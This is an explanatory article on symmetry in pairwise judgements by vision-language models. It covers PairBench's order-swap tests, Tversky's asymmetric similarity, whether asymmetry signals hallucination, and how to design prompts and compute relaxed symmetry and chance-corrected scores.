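# Swapping the two items: symmetry of pairwise judgements by vision-language models, and whether asymmetry signals hallucination

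## What symmetry means and when to expect it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. One use of VLMs is comparison, such as rating how alike two pictures are, picking the picture that fits a caption better, or deciding whether two photographs show the same object. In most such comparisons the order of the two items carries no information, so the answer should stay the same when the items are swapped. This property is called symmetry. *PAIRBENCH* (Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2025) ran a set of comparison tests on VLMs and found that most were not exactly symmetric.

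In one case, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a photograph of a tomato, mozzarella and basil sandwich and a copy with altered colours. The prompt asked for a similarity score from 1 to 10 and told the model to disregard changes of colour, so the right score was 10. With the same wording both times, GPT-4o gave 8 when the original photograph came first and 3 when the recoloured copy did. A single pair of answers cannot prove that order caused the gap, since a VLM may also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, but a five-point drop on a ten-point scale is large enough to need explaining.

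### How a model compares two items

*CAST* (Dagan, Loginova and Batra, 2024) describes a VLM as combining an image encoder, which turns a picture into numerical features, with a component that does the same for text. The model learns to relate the two in training. To get a comparison, the user supplies a question and two items; in the sandwich prompt, the question came first and the two pictures followed. The model typically processes the question and items as one sequence, then writes its answer piece by piece. One picture has to come before the other in that sequence, even when the question treats them alike.

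Older tools for comparing images avoid this problem. An image encoder used alone represents two pictures as lists of numbers u and v, and the usual measure of their likeness is the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|). Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the score is symmetric by construction, as Feizi and colleagues point out. A VLM's judgement is not guaranteed to be symmetric, because the prompt with the plain sandwich first and the prompt with the recoloured one first are different inputs. Only training can teach the model to give them the same answer.

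What "the same answer" means depends on the kind of verdict. With a similarity score it is plain equality. Write s(a,b) for the score a model gives when item a stands first and item b second. Symmetry then requires

s(a,b) = s(b,a).

When the judgement is a preference, the model's answer has to change after the swap for its verdict to stay the same. Suppose a user asks which of two images fits a caption better and the model answers "the first". After the swap, the same image is second, so a symmetric model must answer "the second". If p(a,b) is the item the model picks, rather than its position, symmetry requires p(a,b) = p(b,a). A model that answers "the first" both times has reversed its preference. Such reversals matter in practice because developers increasingly use VLMs as judges to evaluate the outputs of other models. *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an evaluation of such judges, found that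 they often missed errors in the outputs, and that pairwise comparison did slightly better than other methods but was still imperfect.

The remaining kind of verdict is a yes or no answer to a question such as whether two photographs show the same person, building or product. The word must stay the same when the photographs are swapped, so r(a,b) = r(b,a).

Symmetry doesn't make a model accurate. A model that gives every pair a 5 is perfectly symmetric but useless. Dagan and colleagues make the same point about consistency in general: a model that confirms every statement would pass their consistency test while often being wrong. However, when a question has one correct answer regardless of order, asymmetry means that at least one of the model's two answers is wrong. In the sandwich case, both of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, by two points in one order and seven in the other.

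### When order may matter

Swapping the two items changes the meaning of some questions because their wording ties a role to a position. "Is the first image brighter than the second?" should get the opposite answer after a swap, so a model that answers yes in both orders has contradicted itself. "What has been added in the second image?" refers to a different set of objects after a swap. When a role belongs to the item itself, order should not affect the answer. A caption is still the caption whether it comes before or after the photograph, so "How well do this image and this caption match?" should get the same score in both orders.

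*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) argues that even similarity judgements need not be symmetric. Psychologists had long modelled objects as points in a space and similarity as closeness, which makes similarity symmetric because the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Tversky argued that a statement such as "a is like b" has a direction, because it compares a subject, a, with a referent, b. People prefer to use the more prominent thing as the referent, so they say that the son resembles the father rather than the reverse.

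His best-known evidence comes from 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. When he asked 69 people which phrasing they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. He then had two groups of 77 people rate the similarity of all the pairs on a 20-point scale. The groups' questions differed only in the order of the countries. Average ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent country was the subject. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

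Tversky's explanation treats each object as a set of features. Let A and B be the features of a and b, and let f measure how much a set of features stands out. Similarity is then

S(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A),

where the first term rewards what the two objects share, the second penalises what only the subject has, and the third penalises what only the referent has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Reversing the comparison and subtracting gives

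S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β) [f(B−A) − f(A−B)].

The difference is zero if α = β or if the two objects' distinctive features have equal total weight. Tversky proposed that people who judge how similar a is to b focus on a, the subject, so that α exceeds β. In an invented example with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the features North Korea and China share are worth 10, those peculiar to North Korea are worth 2, and those peculiar to China are worth 6. North Korea's similarity to China is then 10 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 7.2, and China's similarity to North Korea is 10 − 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.8.

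Under the formula, the asymmetry should disappear when α = β. Tversky expected this, and therefore equal judgements in both orders, for the instruction "Assess the degree to which a and b are similar to each other", which is not directional, unlike "Assess the degree to which a is similar to b".

Pictures can produce the same effect as countries. Tversky showed two groups of 67 people 16 pairs of geometric figures and asked how similar the left figure was to the right one. Ratings were higher when the less regular or less complex figure was on the left, as the subject of the comparison. In *Transformation Direction Influences Shape-Similarity Judgments*, people watched one object morph into another and then rated how similar two still images from the sequence were. Ratings were higher when the earlier image was the referent.

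Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's result with animals and countries but at first found no asymmetry. Their animal pairs averaged 4.88 on a nine-point scale in both directions. Asymmetric ratings appeared only when the same people rated both directions, and Aguilar and Medin concluded that the effect requires "quite circumscribed conditions". A much larger replication of the country study, with more than 3,500 people rating similarity, later found no effect of order.

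Researchers also disagree about what causes the asymmetry. The five experiments in *Similar, and similar concepts* (1996) reproduced it for 20 predicates that everyone takes to be symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". The paper attributes the asymmetry to grammar, because the noun in subject position becomes the thing being compared, even if it is a nonsense word. "North Korea and Red China are similar" puts both countries in the subject and reads as a mutual relation. This account differs from Tversky's on the concept of similarity, but both support putting the two items together in the subject to get a symmetric answer.

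The wording may also not specify in what respect two things are being compared, and their order can then affect the interpretation. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), people rated how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and some ratings changed with the order of the pairs. One likely reason is that "hairdresser : comb" followed by "pitcher : baseball" suggests people handling things, while the reverse order brings to mind a pitcher's role in the game, which has no counterpart in hairdressing. A prompt that specifies the respect, as the sandwich prompt did by excluding colour, removes much of this ambiguity.

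People are also sensitive to order for reasons unrelated to wording. In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner observed that the order in which people lift two weights affects which one they judge heavier, and *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* notes that researchers have since found such time-order errors in vision, hearing and taste. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) reviews a related effect, in which order changes how finely people can tell two stimuli apart. These effects are errors because the order doesn't change the stimuli themselves, and a VLM that made similar errors would be wrong too, even though people also make them.

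For a tester, then, the fairness of the demand depends on the question:

| Question | What should happen after the swap |
|---|---|
| "Ignoring colour, how similar are these two images?" | Same score |
| "Do these two images show the same object?" | Same yes or no |
| "Which image fits the caption better?" | Same image, opposite label |
| "How similar is the first image to the second?" | Usually the same score, but a difference is defensible |
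| "Is the first image brighter than the second?" | Opposite answer, unless they are equally bright |
| "What does the second image add to the first?" | A new answer to a new question |

It is fair to expect symmetry for the wordings in the first three rows. For the wording in the fourth row, symmetry has to be justified by how the judgement will be used. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopping assistant. If one customer asks whether phone A is similar to phone B and another asks whether B is similar to A, the shop wants both to get the same answer.

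The same researchers tested eight text-only language models of that period on Tversky's country pairs, using directional and non-directional wordings. Fewer than one in ten of the 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness setting showed the human pattern while also treating the two directions alike when both appeared in one prompt. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results in 96 tests, so this is weak evidence that language models share the human tendency. Three of the positive results came from the neutral wording "how similar are A and B?", which suggests that a non-directional question makes symmetry reasonable to expect but does not guarantee it.

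The human findings do not explain the asymmetry in GPT-4o's sandwich scores. The prompt asked for "the similarity of the images", which has no direction. Even if the model had treated the first picture as the subject, Tversky's account would predict a higher score with the recoloured copy first, because a variant resembles its original more than the original resembles the variant. GPT-4o gave the higher score with the original first.

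### Hallucination, and the proposed link

In work on VLMs, a hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a mismatch between the generated text and the visual content, and groups cases by whether the model gets an object's category, attributes or relation to other objects wrong. This definition covers both inventing objects and misreading ones that are present. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two. It classes an object that does not exist in the input as an "existence" hallucination, and a cat described as a dog, or one car counted as two, as wrong attributes. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) also treats errors about an object's type, number or location as hallucinations.

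A bad score is something else, and the failures that Feizi and colleagues print show the difference. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, scored two unrelated pictures 7 in one order and 1 in the other. In justifying the 7 it wrote that the images were alike in "featuring parrots", although one of them, by its own description, showed a spider web on wood. That is invented content. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro gave a sandwich and its recoloured copy a 10 with the plain picture first. With the recoloured one first it gave a 1, and took that picture for a mould, possibly for dental work. There was an object in the picture and the model misread it. GPT-4o did neither. In both orders it recognised a sandwich and correctly noted the odd colouring of one picture; it then called the resemblance high in one answer and weak in the other. Its error lay in the weighing. (The prompt did require the score before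 the reason, so the reason may not reveal what led to the score.)

The distinction between a wrong score and a hallucination matters for testing the suggestion that asymmetry is a warning sign of hallucination. If every wrong score counted as a hallucination, every asymmetric verdict would contain one by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. The suggestion is initially plausible because models that are unsure tend to be inconsistent, and Dagan and colleagues note that other researchers already use inconsistency to detect hallucinations. Models also hallucinate when making comparisons. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found that even the best models they tested did so when reasoning across several scenes.

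The claim that asymmetry signals hallucination has two forms, which need different evidence. The first compares models and says that VLMs with less symmetric verdicts also hallucinate more. This can be tested by ranking many models on both traits. The main support so far is a correlation of 0.43 across 23 models between symmetry and scores on HallusionBench, a benchmark of questions about images that can lead a model to answer from habit or be misled by an illusion. The second form concerns individual answers and says that when a verdict changes with the swap, at least one of the two answers contains a hallucination. Testing this requires checking the answers against the images.

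Either form could be true without the other. Weak models might be both asymmetric and prone to hallucination because they are weak, with the two faults appearing in different answers. Or hallucinations might cluster in every model's asymmetric verdicts, even though ranking the models by asymmetry and by hallucination gives different orders. The within-answer form is false if it is meant as a rule without exceptions, because GPT-4o's verdict changed in the sandwich example although neither written answer invented or misread anything. That example is still consistent with the weaker claim that asymmetric verdicts contain hallucinations more often than symmetric ones do.

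## Choosing the pairs and wording the prompt

Testing either form of the claim requires a measure of symmetry, and the result depends heavily on which pairs the tester picks and how the prompt describes the task. For PairBench, for example, Feizi and colleagues made the pairs mostly by editing existing photographs, without paying experts to label them, so anyone can repeat the method with other images.

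### Images and edits

Feizi and colleagues drew their images from three public collections. They took 500 random images from COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and another 500 from ImageNet-100, which contains pictures sorted into 100 categories. They also used all of WhatsUp, which has two subsets of 418 and 408 images. Each WhatsUp photograph shows two objects and has a caption saying how they are arranged.

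They altered the COCO and ImageNet-100 images in five ways: random colour changes, rotation, blur, a shift of perspective, and elastic distortion, which warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber. Each edit has its own set of pairs, so a tester can see whether a model copes with blur but not with rotation. In WhatsUp, the basic change is to the position of the same two objects, which the collection's existing photographs already show in different arrangements. Five further WhatsUp sets combine the change of position with one of the five edits. The image-text pairs change only the stated position, because the edits can't be applied to the meaning of a caption.

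A tester who makes a pair by editing an image knows exactly how the two versions differ, but the differences are artificial. A model that is symmetric on a sandwich and a purple copy of it may not be symmetric on two similar chairs in a catalogue, and few users will ask for the first kind of comparison. The right strength for an edit is also hard to judge by eye. *VLM-RobustBench*, a test of 15 VLMs under 133 combinations of distortion and strength, found that the visual severity of a distortion only weakly predicts how difficult it is for models. It is safer to try several strengths on a model and see where its accuracy drops.

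### Three types of pair

Each original image goes into three pairs, and each pair has a target score from 1 to 10. The target depends on whether the prompt tells the model to ignore the edit (the "invariant" setting) or to take it into account (the "sensitive" setting).

| Type of pair | What accompanies the original image | Target if the edit should be ignored | Target if the edit should count |
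|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | The same image at 95% of its size, or its correct caption | 10 | 10 |
| Transformed | An edited copy, or a caption with the position changed | 10 | 8 |
| Irrelevant | An edited version of a random other image or caption | 1 | 1 |

The identical and irrelevant pairs help identify models that give every pair the same score. They also inflate symmetry, because most models can tell that two copies of a photograph match and that a bus doesn't resemble a bowl of fruit, whichever comes first. If a model is symmetric on all the identical and irrelevant pairs but on only 55% of the transformed ones, and there are equal numbers of each type, its overall symmetry is (100 + 100 + 55) / 3 = 85%. That figure hides a failure on nearly half of the pairs that require careful looking. PairBench's overall scores pool the three types, but a tester should report them separately.

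Some irrelevant pairs are hard to judge, as InternVL2.5-8B's error with the spider web and the parrots showed. Random selection can also pair two pictures that share a subject, and a target of 1 is too low for those.

Each pair is built with the original first, so reversing it always puts the edited item first. A gap between the two scores may therefore come from the model misreading a distorted picture it sees first, as Gemini-1.5-Pro did with the purple sandwich, rather than from a general preference for one position. Recording which order scored higher helps to separate these explanations.

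### Harder pairs

The WhatsUp image pairs are harder than the others because nearly all the interesting ones involve spatial position, a known weakness of VLMs. PairBench's accuracy measure, MMScore, measures how well a model's scores predict the correct ones, with a maximum of 100. When the prompt included an instruction to take blur into account, Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 90 on COCO. On the WhatsUp pairs that combined blur with a change of position, it scored 38 and 45 in the two subsets. These results are for a 2024 model and measure accuracy rather than symmetry, but they show how much the choice of images matters.

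Natural near-duplicates, such as two frames from one video, can be harder still. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) contains 13,000 questions about very similar images, including video frames, chest X-rays of one patient from different visits, and factory products with larger and smaller defects. People answered 95.5% of a sample correctly, while the best of the 12 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, managed 77.8% on the whole test set. Newer models still showed major weaknesses in detecting subtle changes on *VDiff-Bench*, a set of 1,756 questions from September 2026.

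The drawback of natural pairs is that their correct answers are less certain. *MLLM-CompBench* (Kil, Mai and colleagues, 2024) contains about 40,000 questions comparing images, such as which of two birds has the longer beak. Its annotators removed ambiguous pairs and kept only questions on which everyone agreed. Yet when five other people answered 140 of the questions, they matched the official answers only 86.5% of the time. Some of the mismatches are surely mistakes by the five people, but others may be errors in the official answers.

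This uncertainty matters less for a symmetry test than for an accuracy test, because we can check whether s(a,b) equals s(b,a) without knowing the correct answer. Knowing it still helps identify which of two conflicting scores is wrong.

A tester using forced choices should either drop tied pairs or allow "same" as an answer. Kil and colleagues' annotators removed, among others, pairs of faces whose degrees of smiling nobody could tell apart. The images in such a pair give a model no basis for a choice, so answering "left" in both orders is weak evidence of how it judges clearer cases. Similarity scores don't have this problem, because two equally broad smiles can get a high score in both orders.

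A tester can also create hard pairs with known answers by controlling the size of the change. Kim and colleagues did this with drawings of simple shapes, testing GPT-4o on 100 pairs for each setting. GPT-4o needed a brightness shift of about 25% to identify the change with more than 70% accuracy. With a 5% shift, its accuracy was little better than the 25% expected from guessing. When one object had appeared or disappeared, it was almost always right in scenes of up to four objects, but its accuracy fell below 60% in scenes of more than 32. For photographs, Kim and colleagues had an image-editing model recolour or remove one object, and people then checked every result. This takes more work than blurring a picture, but the pairs look natural and the correct answer is known.

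A good test set would therefore contain simple edits, graded edits and natural pairs, with a separate symmetry score for each, because a single average depends mostly on how many easy pairs the tester included.

### Telling the model what to ignore

The prompt needs to specify whether the model should count the edit as a difference or ignore it. Otherwise, a low score for a blurred copy could mean either that the model detected the blur or that it failed to recognise the scene. Feizi and colleagues used both instructions, which shows whether a model can detect a change and also ignore it when told to.

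The prompt for the sensitive setting is vaguer. It says that the score should fall if one image is blurred, but not by how much, so the target of 8 is only a convention. Feizi and colleagues allowed for this by choosing an accuracy measure that doesn't require exact matches. The vagueness still affects symmetry, because a model with no fixed deduction to apply can more easily deduct different amounts in the two orders. In one case Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, gave a photograph and its blurred copy 6 in one order and 9 in the other. Either score could be defended for a slightly blurred copy, but a model applying one standard would not give both. Stating the size of the deduction in the prompt would remove this freedom, but the test would then measure whether the model follows a rule rather than how it judges.

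### Five templates

Results can also depend on the wording of a prompt, so PairBench has five templates for image pairs and five for image-text pairs, and picks one at random for each pair. This prevents one poorly worded template from distorting all the results. However, each pair appears in only one wording, so the test cannot show whether a particular asymmetry would remain if the prompt were reworded. Running every pair with all five templates would show this, but it would take five times as many queries.

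Feizi and colleagues intended the templates to mean the same thing, but one of the image-pair templates differs. In that template, identical images that fail the stated condition should get a "moderate" score, whereas in the other four they need only score higher than unrelated images. The Qwen2-VL-7B example used the "moderate" template, so the model's score of 6 arguably followed the prompt better than the target of 8 did.

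Because of such differences, both orders need the same template. Otherwise a model might give 6 under one wording and 8 under another, and the tester would mistake an effect of wording for an effect of order. PairBench appears to have used the same template in both orders. The paper describes its opening example as using identical text with only the image order changed, and each of the six failures in its appendix shows a single prompt for both answers. But its general rule is to choose a random template "for each data pair", which does not explicitly rule out a new choice for the reversed pair. Anyone repeating the test should choose the template once per pair and reuse it after the swap.

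The image-text templates contain a more serious inconsistency. All five describe a scale from 0 to 10, but their answer format shows a score from 1 to 10, and PairBench accepts only scores from 1 to 10. A model that gives an unrelated caption 0 in both orders has followed the described scale and is perfectly symmetric, but the relaxed symmetry score counts the pair as a failure because it requires two valid scores. The instructions, answer format and scoring code should all use the same scale.

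### The size of the test

With 500 images and three pairs per image, each edit of COCO or ImageNet-100 yields 1,500 pairs. The paper lists twice as many comparisons, 3,000, for each edit. Running those pairs in both orders under both instructions would take 6,000 calls to the model. The paper's total of 69,648 comparisons, which it rounds to 70,000, covers only the image pairs, and the image-text pairs add 6,608.

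Most of these comparisons reuse the same 1,826 source images. Fifteen pairs made from one photograph are not independent evidence, because a model that misreads the photograph in one pair may misread it in the others. A tester with a limited budget will usually learn more from new photographs than from more edits of the same ones.

### Swaps that change nothing

Some of PairBench's symmetry scores for image-text pairs are meaningless. Phi-3.5-vision, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the InternVL models all appeared fully symmetric on one of the datasets. Feizi and colleagues explain that these models' prompt format accepts an image only at the beginning. The software therefore put the photograph first even when the tester supplied the caption first, so the model received the same input in both orders. The paper's note names the WhatsUp image pairs, but the explanation makes sense only for the image-text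 pairs.

The false result also raises these models' averages. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's published symmetry across the four datasets is 75.1%. If the datasets count equally and one contributed an automatic 100%, the average for the other three is (4 × 75.1 − 100) / 3 = 66.8%. Models that accept either order did not get an automatic 100%, and GPT-4o scored low on the image-text pairs. The correlation between symmetry and HallusionBench scores uses the same averages.

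To prevent this fault, the tester should inspect the input the model receives after all formatting. If both orders produce the same input, the pair should count as neither a success nor a failure. The swap test on image-text pairs does not apply to a model that always takes the image first.

How the two images are presented also matters. Kil and colleagues joined them side by side into one picture, so a swap exchanged their left and right positions. If the images are sent separately, a swap changes their order in the input instead. Kim and colleagues found that joining the images lowered the average accuracy of GPT-5-main, another OpenAI model, from 71.3% to 68.2%. A symmetry score from one arrangement may not hold for the other, so a tester should use the intended application's arrangement.

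### Questions that mention position

Some questions have the opposite fault and make a sound model look asymmetric. In one of Kil and colleagues' examples, the question is which trait the left butterfly has but the right one lacks, so even a model with perfect perception will change its answer after a swap.

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) present FACET-PROBE, an audit of how 18 models respond to reordered inputs. Their image tests drew on two existing sets of multi-image questions: the general Mantis-Eval and the medical MedFrameQA. They excluded every item whose question or answer options explicitly referred to an image's position. This removed 52 of the 70 Mantis-Eval items but only 5 of the 200 MedFrameQA items.

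With only 18 Mantis-Eval items left, Paruchuri and colleagues based their conclusions about image order mainly on the 195 remaining medical items. That makes the results cleaner but narrower, since they come largely from one field. Before applying the screen, they had also sampled changed answers to study why image order matters, and they now treat that part of the study as exploratory.

Items need not be excluded when only the answer says "left" or "right". If the question is "Which bird has the longer beak?", the tester can translate the answer back to the bird. Translation is harder when the options describe a change. Under the standard prompt in *VLM-SubtleBench*, differences describe the second image relative to the first unless the options specify otherwise, so "a circle has disappeared" becomes "a circle has appeared" after a swap. A tester could rewrite the options to match, but that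 would change the wording as well as the order, so it is better to drop such items from a symmetry test.

A search for words such as "first", "second", "left" and "right" will find most references to image position. Someone should still read the results, because the search will also match phrases such as "the left lung", which doesn't refer to image position, and miss references such as "the previous picture".

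### A complete example

The following prompt applies these points to a photograph of a market stall and a blurred copy. It gives one criterion for comparing the pictures, uses one scale throughout and never refers to either picture by position. Unlike PairBench's templates, it requires the reason before the score. Kim and colleagues found that reasoning before answering raised GPT-5-main's average accuracy from 71.3% to 73.1%.

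The lines in italics stand for the images themselves. The model should not see file names or labels, since a word like "blurred" would give away the difference. The correct score is 10 in both orders.

**Original order**

> Compare what these two pictures show: which objects are present, how many there are and how they are arranged. Ignore sharpness completely. If the only difference is that one picture is blurrier than the other, treat them as a perfect match.
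>
> Write one sentence explaining your judgement. Then, on a new line, write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 10. Use 1 if the pictures have nothing in common and 10 if they match perfectly.
>
> *Photograph of the market stall, sharp*
>
> *Photograph of the market stall, blurred*

**Swapped order**

> Compare what these two pictures show: which objects are present, how many there are and how they are arranged. Ignore sharpness completely. If the only difference is that one picture is blurrier than the other, treat them as a perfect match.
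>
> Write one sentence explaining your judgement. Then, on a new line, write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 10. Use 1 if the pictures have nothing in common and 10 if they match perfectly.
>
> *Photograph of the market stall, blurred*
>
> *Photograph of the market stall, sharp*

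## Computing the relaxed symmetry score

Scoring every pair in both orders gives two scores per pair, which the tester must combine into one figure for the model. Requiring the two scores to be equal would be strict on a ten-point scale, because a model that gave 7 and then 8 would fail as badly as one that gave 1 and then 10. Feizi and colleagues therefore count a pair as symmetric if its two scores differ by no more than a tolerance, ε (epsilon). They call the resulting score ε-RelaxSym.

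### The formula

For a test set of N pairs,

ε-RelaxSym = (1/N) Σ m(a,b),

where the sum runs over all the pairs and

m(a,b) = 1 if both scores are valid and |s(a,b) − s(b,a)| ≤ ε,

m(a,b) = 0 otherwise.

As before, s(a,b) is the score the model gives when a comes first. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so it doesn't matter which order scored higher. N is the number of pairs, and each pair takes two calls to the model.

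A valid score lies between 1 and 10 and appears in the format the prompt asked for. PairBench records anything else as −1, and the pair then counts as asymmetric. The code has to check validity before it subtracts, because two invalid answers would otherwise both be −1, differ by 0 and count as perfectly symmetric.

With ε = 0, the two scores must be exactly equal. Raising ε never lowers the symmetry score, and at ε = 9, the largest possible gap on the scale, every pair with two valid scores passes. PairBench's default is ε = 1.

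### A worked example

Suppose a model scores the ten invented pairs below under an instruction to count the edit as a difference.

| Pair | Type | Original first | Original second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Identical | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Irrelevant | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Transformed | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | Transformed | 8 | 7 | 1 |
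| 7 | Transformed | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 | Transformed | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | Transformed | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | Transformed | 9 | "high" | invalid |

Four pairs have a gap of 0, two have a gap of 1 and two have a gap of 2. Pair 9 fails at all three tolerances. Pair 10 also fails at all three because "high" is not a number.

| Tolerance | All ten pairs | Without pair 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 4/10 = 40% | 4/9 = 44% |
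| ε = 1 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/9 = 67% |
| ε = 2 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/9 = 89% |

The choice of tolerance changes the result by 40 points here, so a symmetry score means little without its ε. At ε = 1, the model passes all four easy pairs but only two of the six transformed ones.

If u is the share of pairs with at least one invalid score, the score in the all-pairs column equals (1 − u) times the score in the valid-pairs column. When u is 0.1, for example, a score of 67% on valid pairs becomes 60% on all pairs. Since an invalid score from either call makes the pair invalid, u is nearly twice the failure rate of single calls. A model that fails at random on 5% of calls loses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of its pairs, so it cannot score above 90.25% on all pairs, even if order never affects its valid scores.

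There is a good argument for PairBench's rule. Anyone who deploys the judge needs a usable score in both orders, and dropping the invalid pairs would reward a model for failing to answer the hard ones. But the rule mixes bad formatting with asymmetry. A clearer prompt or a more forgiving parser can fix the formatting, though neither will make the model's judgements more symmetric. It is sensible to publish both columns and the share of invalid pairs, and to note whether the invalid answers cluster in one order, since a model that answers properly only when the original comes first is also sensitive to order.

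### What the score leaves out

RelaxSym treats every gap above the tolerance alike. For example, Feizi and colleagues show a failure by Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model from Microsoft, on two pictures of people and motorcycles in a bar. The model gave the pair a 1 in one order, saying the distortion made comparison impossible, and a 10 in the other, saying the pictures were identical. This is the widest gap the scale permits, but it lowers the RelaxSym score by exactly as much as a gap of 2.

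Small gaps can also change decisions. If an online shop merges two listings whenever their photographs score 8 or more, the shop would merge the listings in pair 6 of the example in one order but not the other, even though the pair counts as symmetric at ε = 1. A tester who knows the threshold in advance should count how often the decision changes, as well as how often the score does.

The relaxed symmetry score also doesn't show the direction of the gap. A model that always gives a score two points higher when the original comes first gets 0% at ε = 1, and so does a model whose two-point gaps go either way at random. A developer could correct the first model by subtracting a constant, but not the second.

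Most seriously, the score doesn't show whether the judge can tell one pair from another. A judge that answers 8 to everything scores 100% at every tolerance. *Are VLM Identity Judgments Logically Consistent?* found such judges when it tested four open VLMs on whether two photographs show the same person, as two of them answered "different" every time. The most accurate model, MiniCPM-V, was right 81.5% of the time but had the lowest symmetry, 74%. CLIP, an image encoder and therefore symmetric by construction, was right only 52.6% of the time.

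### How much agreement to expect by chance

A judge that ignores the pictures can get unearned credit even if its scores vary. Suppose it picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random, separately for each order. Of the 100 equally likely combinations of two scores, 10 are equal and 18 differ by one, so the judge gets 28% on average at ε = 1. At ε = 2 it gets 44%.

How strict the test is depends on the scale as well as the tolerance ε. With ε = 1, two random scores agree within one point 52% of the time on a scale of 1 to 5 (13 of 25 combinations), but only about 3% of the time on a scale of 1 to 100.

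Real models do not use all ten scores equally often, and the more they favour a few, the more often two unrelated answers will agree. A tester can calculate a baseline for a particular model from the scores it gave:

1. Discard the pairs with an invalid score.
2. Find the share of pairs that got each score i with the original first. Call it p(i).
3. Find the share that got each score j with the original second. Call it q(j).
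4. Multiply p(i) by q(j) for every combination in which i and j differ by at most ε, and add up the products.

The total, C, is the agreement we would expect if we shuffled the second column of scores, so that the two scores in each row no longer came from the same pair.

In the worked example, nine pairs are valid. With the original first, the scores were 10 twice, 1 twice, 8 four times and 7 once. At ε = 1, each 10 matches three of the nine scores in the other column (two 10s and a 9), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 matches. The 1s give 2 × 2 = 4, the 8s give 4 × 3 = 12 and the 7 gives 3. In total, 25 of the 81 combinations match, so C = 31%.

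The model's actual agreement on those pairs, R, was 67%. One way to combine the two figures is

(R − C) / (1 − C),

which is 0 for agreement at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, makes the same correction. Here it comes to 0.52. For a judge that always answers 8, both R and C are 1 and the fraction becomes 0/0. That is the right result, because a test on which the judge never varied its answer gives no evidence about order.

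Agreement above this baseline shows only that the scores depend on the pair, possibly just because the model can tell a match from an unrelated picture. For the five valid transformed pairs alone, the same calculation gives a baseline of 60%, and the model's agreement was 40%. Five pairs are too few to draw a conclusion from the shortfall, but all of the model's advantage over chance came from distinguishing the types of pair.

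A perfect judge would not beat the narrower baseline either, because it would give every transformed pair an 8 and shuffling would change nothing. The narrower baseline becomes informative when the correct scores vary within a type, such as when the tester blurs pictures by different amounts.

### MMScore and the case of Phi-3.5-vision

The simplest protection against a constant judge is to report a measure of accuracy next to the symmetry score. PairBench's is MMScore, the normalised mutual information between the model's scores and the correct ones. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the model's score and T the correct one,

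I(S;T) = Σ P(s,t) log [ P(s,t) / (P(s) P(t)) ],

where P(s,t) is the share of answers in which the model gave s and the correct score was t. If the two are unrelated, P(s,t) equals P(s)P(t), every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. A judge that always answers 8 therefore gets an MMScore of 0.

Normalising puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, which PairBench reports as a percentage. Feizi and colleagues do not specify how they normalise. A common method, used in the calculations below, divides I(S;T) by the average of the two entropies, H(S) and H(T). Entropy measures how varied a set of scores is:

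H(S) = −Σ P(s) log P(s).

It is 0 when every score is the same and largest when all the scores are equally common.

MMScore doesn't require exact matches, so a judge that gives every transformed pair a 6 instead of an 8 loses no points, provided it uses 6 only for those pairs. But MMScore also ignores the order of the numbers, so a judge that gave identical pictures 1 and unrelated ones 10 could still get 100%.

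Phi-3.5-vision's results show why the two figures should be read together. Its 1-RelaxSym was 90.13%, the fourth highest of the ten leading models in PairBench's summary, while its MMScore of 29.65% was the lowest. Excluding the automatic 100% from its image-first prompt format, as with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, lowers its average 1-RelaxSym to 86.8%, which is still high.

Phi-3.5-vision also had the least varied scores. PairBench measures variety by the entropy of the valid scores, which it calls "smoothness". Phi-3.5-vision's was 0.64, and the next lowest was 1.17. Two scores drawn at random from a model's answers are equal with probability Σ P(s)², which is at least e^(−H) if the entropy H uses natural logarithms. For H = 0.64, this lower bound is 53%, or 64% if the logarithms are to base 2. Allowing a difference of one point can only raise the probability of a match. So more than half of Phi-3.5-vision's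 pairs would have passed even if its answer in one order were unrelated to its answer in the other.

Low variety is not a fault in itself. When the prompt says to ignore the edit, two-thirds of PairBench's correct scores are 10 and one-third are 1, which also gives an entropy of 0.64. When the edit should count, the correct scores are 10, 8 and 1 in equal numbers, which gives 1.10. A perfect judge would therefore average 0.87, closer to Phi-3.5-vision's figure than to GPT-4o's 1.54.

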